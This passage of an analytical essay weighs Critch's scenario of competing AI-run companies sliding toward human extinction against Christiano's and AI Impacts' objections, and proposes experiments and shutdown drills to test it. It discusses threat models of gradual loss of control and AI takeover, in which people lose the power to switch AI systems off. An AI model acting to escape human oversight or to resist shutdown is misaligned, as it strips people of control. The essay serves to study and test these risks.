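Obedient machines could plausibly make things worse in this way, but it isn't obvious that this would lead to extinction. A board might give up monthly meetings to stay competitive and still refuse to let the oxygen run out. Extinction would require competitive pressure to stay strong even when the owners' lives are at stake, and attempts at agreement to keep failing even though every owner, and every AI that serves one, would want them to succeed.

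How bad the outcome is depends heavily on how large an advantage a company gains by neglecting people. Suppose careful companies grow by 10% a year and careless ones by 11%, and each group starts with half the economy. After 50 years the careful companies still have 39% of it, which leaves time for laws and treaties. If the careless ones grow by 30% a year instead, the careful companies have only about 3% after 20 years. Christiano thinks looking after humanity would take a very small share of what such an economy could produce. Critch agrees about the long run, but expects the advantage from neglecting people to be significant early on, when companies are racing to automate.

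*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives a later version of the story that answers some of these objections. Its companies no longer aim only at production, but at a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that they learned by imitating human executives. This goal is more plausible, though it also makes Christiano partly right, because imitating executives is a poor way to make a company serve everyone. The ending is also less certain. In the best case people shut the companies down and endure decades of economic disruption, and in the worst case there is war or extinction.

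Christiano thinks such dangers are real. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a gradual loss of control to AI systems, and in the discussion below it he agreed that a takeover by force would soon follow. But he said there that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem of AI systems' intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Has anything ever gone that badly?

A reader who admired Critch's post objected that the economy it describes is too efficient, since large companies can survive for a long time without adopting the best methods and customers sometimes rebel. In AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues raise two broader doubts. They know of no case in which competition of this kind led to an outcome as bad as extinction. They also point out that advanced AI could improve such situations,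 perhaps more than it worsens them. For instance, countries in an arms race may race less if they have better information about who is ahead.

The lack of a precedent for human extinction is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to record one. Lesser disasters are more informative. Competition has produced some very bad ones, including arms races and collapsed fisheries, but people usually kept the power to stop, and survivors could rebuild. In Critch's stories, people lose that power, so past recoveries are reassuring only as long as people can still switch the machines off. Critch and Russell make this point about the flash crash, where people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage.

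A stronger objection is that AI may help people cooperate. If machines can negotiate thousands of business deals a day, they should be able to negotiate a limit on the race and check that everyone keeps to it. But the pricing programs and the speculators who created bubbles cooperated very well, at the expense of people outside the arrangement. Better cooperation among companies would protect humanity only if the people affected had some say in what the companies agreed.

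### Testing the story one step at a time

Experiments can test most of the steps that might lead to extinction, though they can't measure its probability. Researchers could build a simulated economy of AI-run companies, first checking that each AI faithfully serves its human owner when it operates alone. They would then vary how much a company gains by skipping its owner's approval, and periodically ask the owners whether they would prefer everyone to slow down. If the owners kept saying they wanted to slow down but kept failing to agree on how, that would support Critch's view. Christiano's view would be much more plausible if the AIs warned their owners early and arranged a limit that held. A control group with human managers would show how much of either result was due to AI.

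Economists could use data from real companies to estimate the most important number, how much faster a business grows when it removes human approval. They would need to compare similar firms over several years, since the firms that automate first may already have been growing faster.

Governments could also test whether people can still turn off AI systems. Once a year, an electricity supplier or a port could run for a day without its AI systems, with staff ready to turn them back on. If the time needed to restore an acceptable service grew from hours to weeks over successive drills, then even if goods in the shops were cheap and plentiful, the fifth step of Critch's story would be under way.
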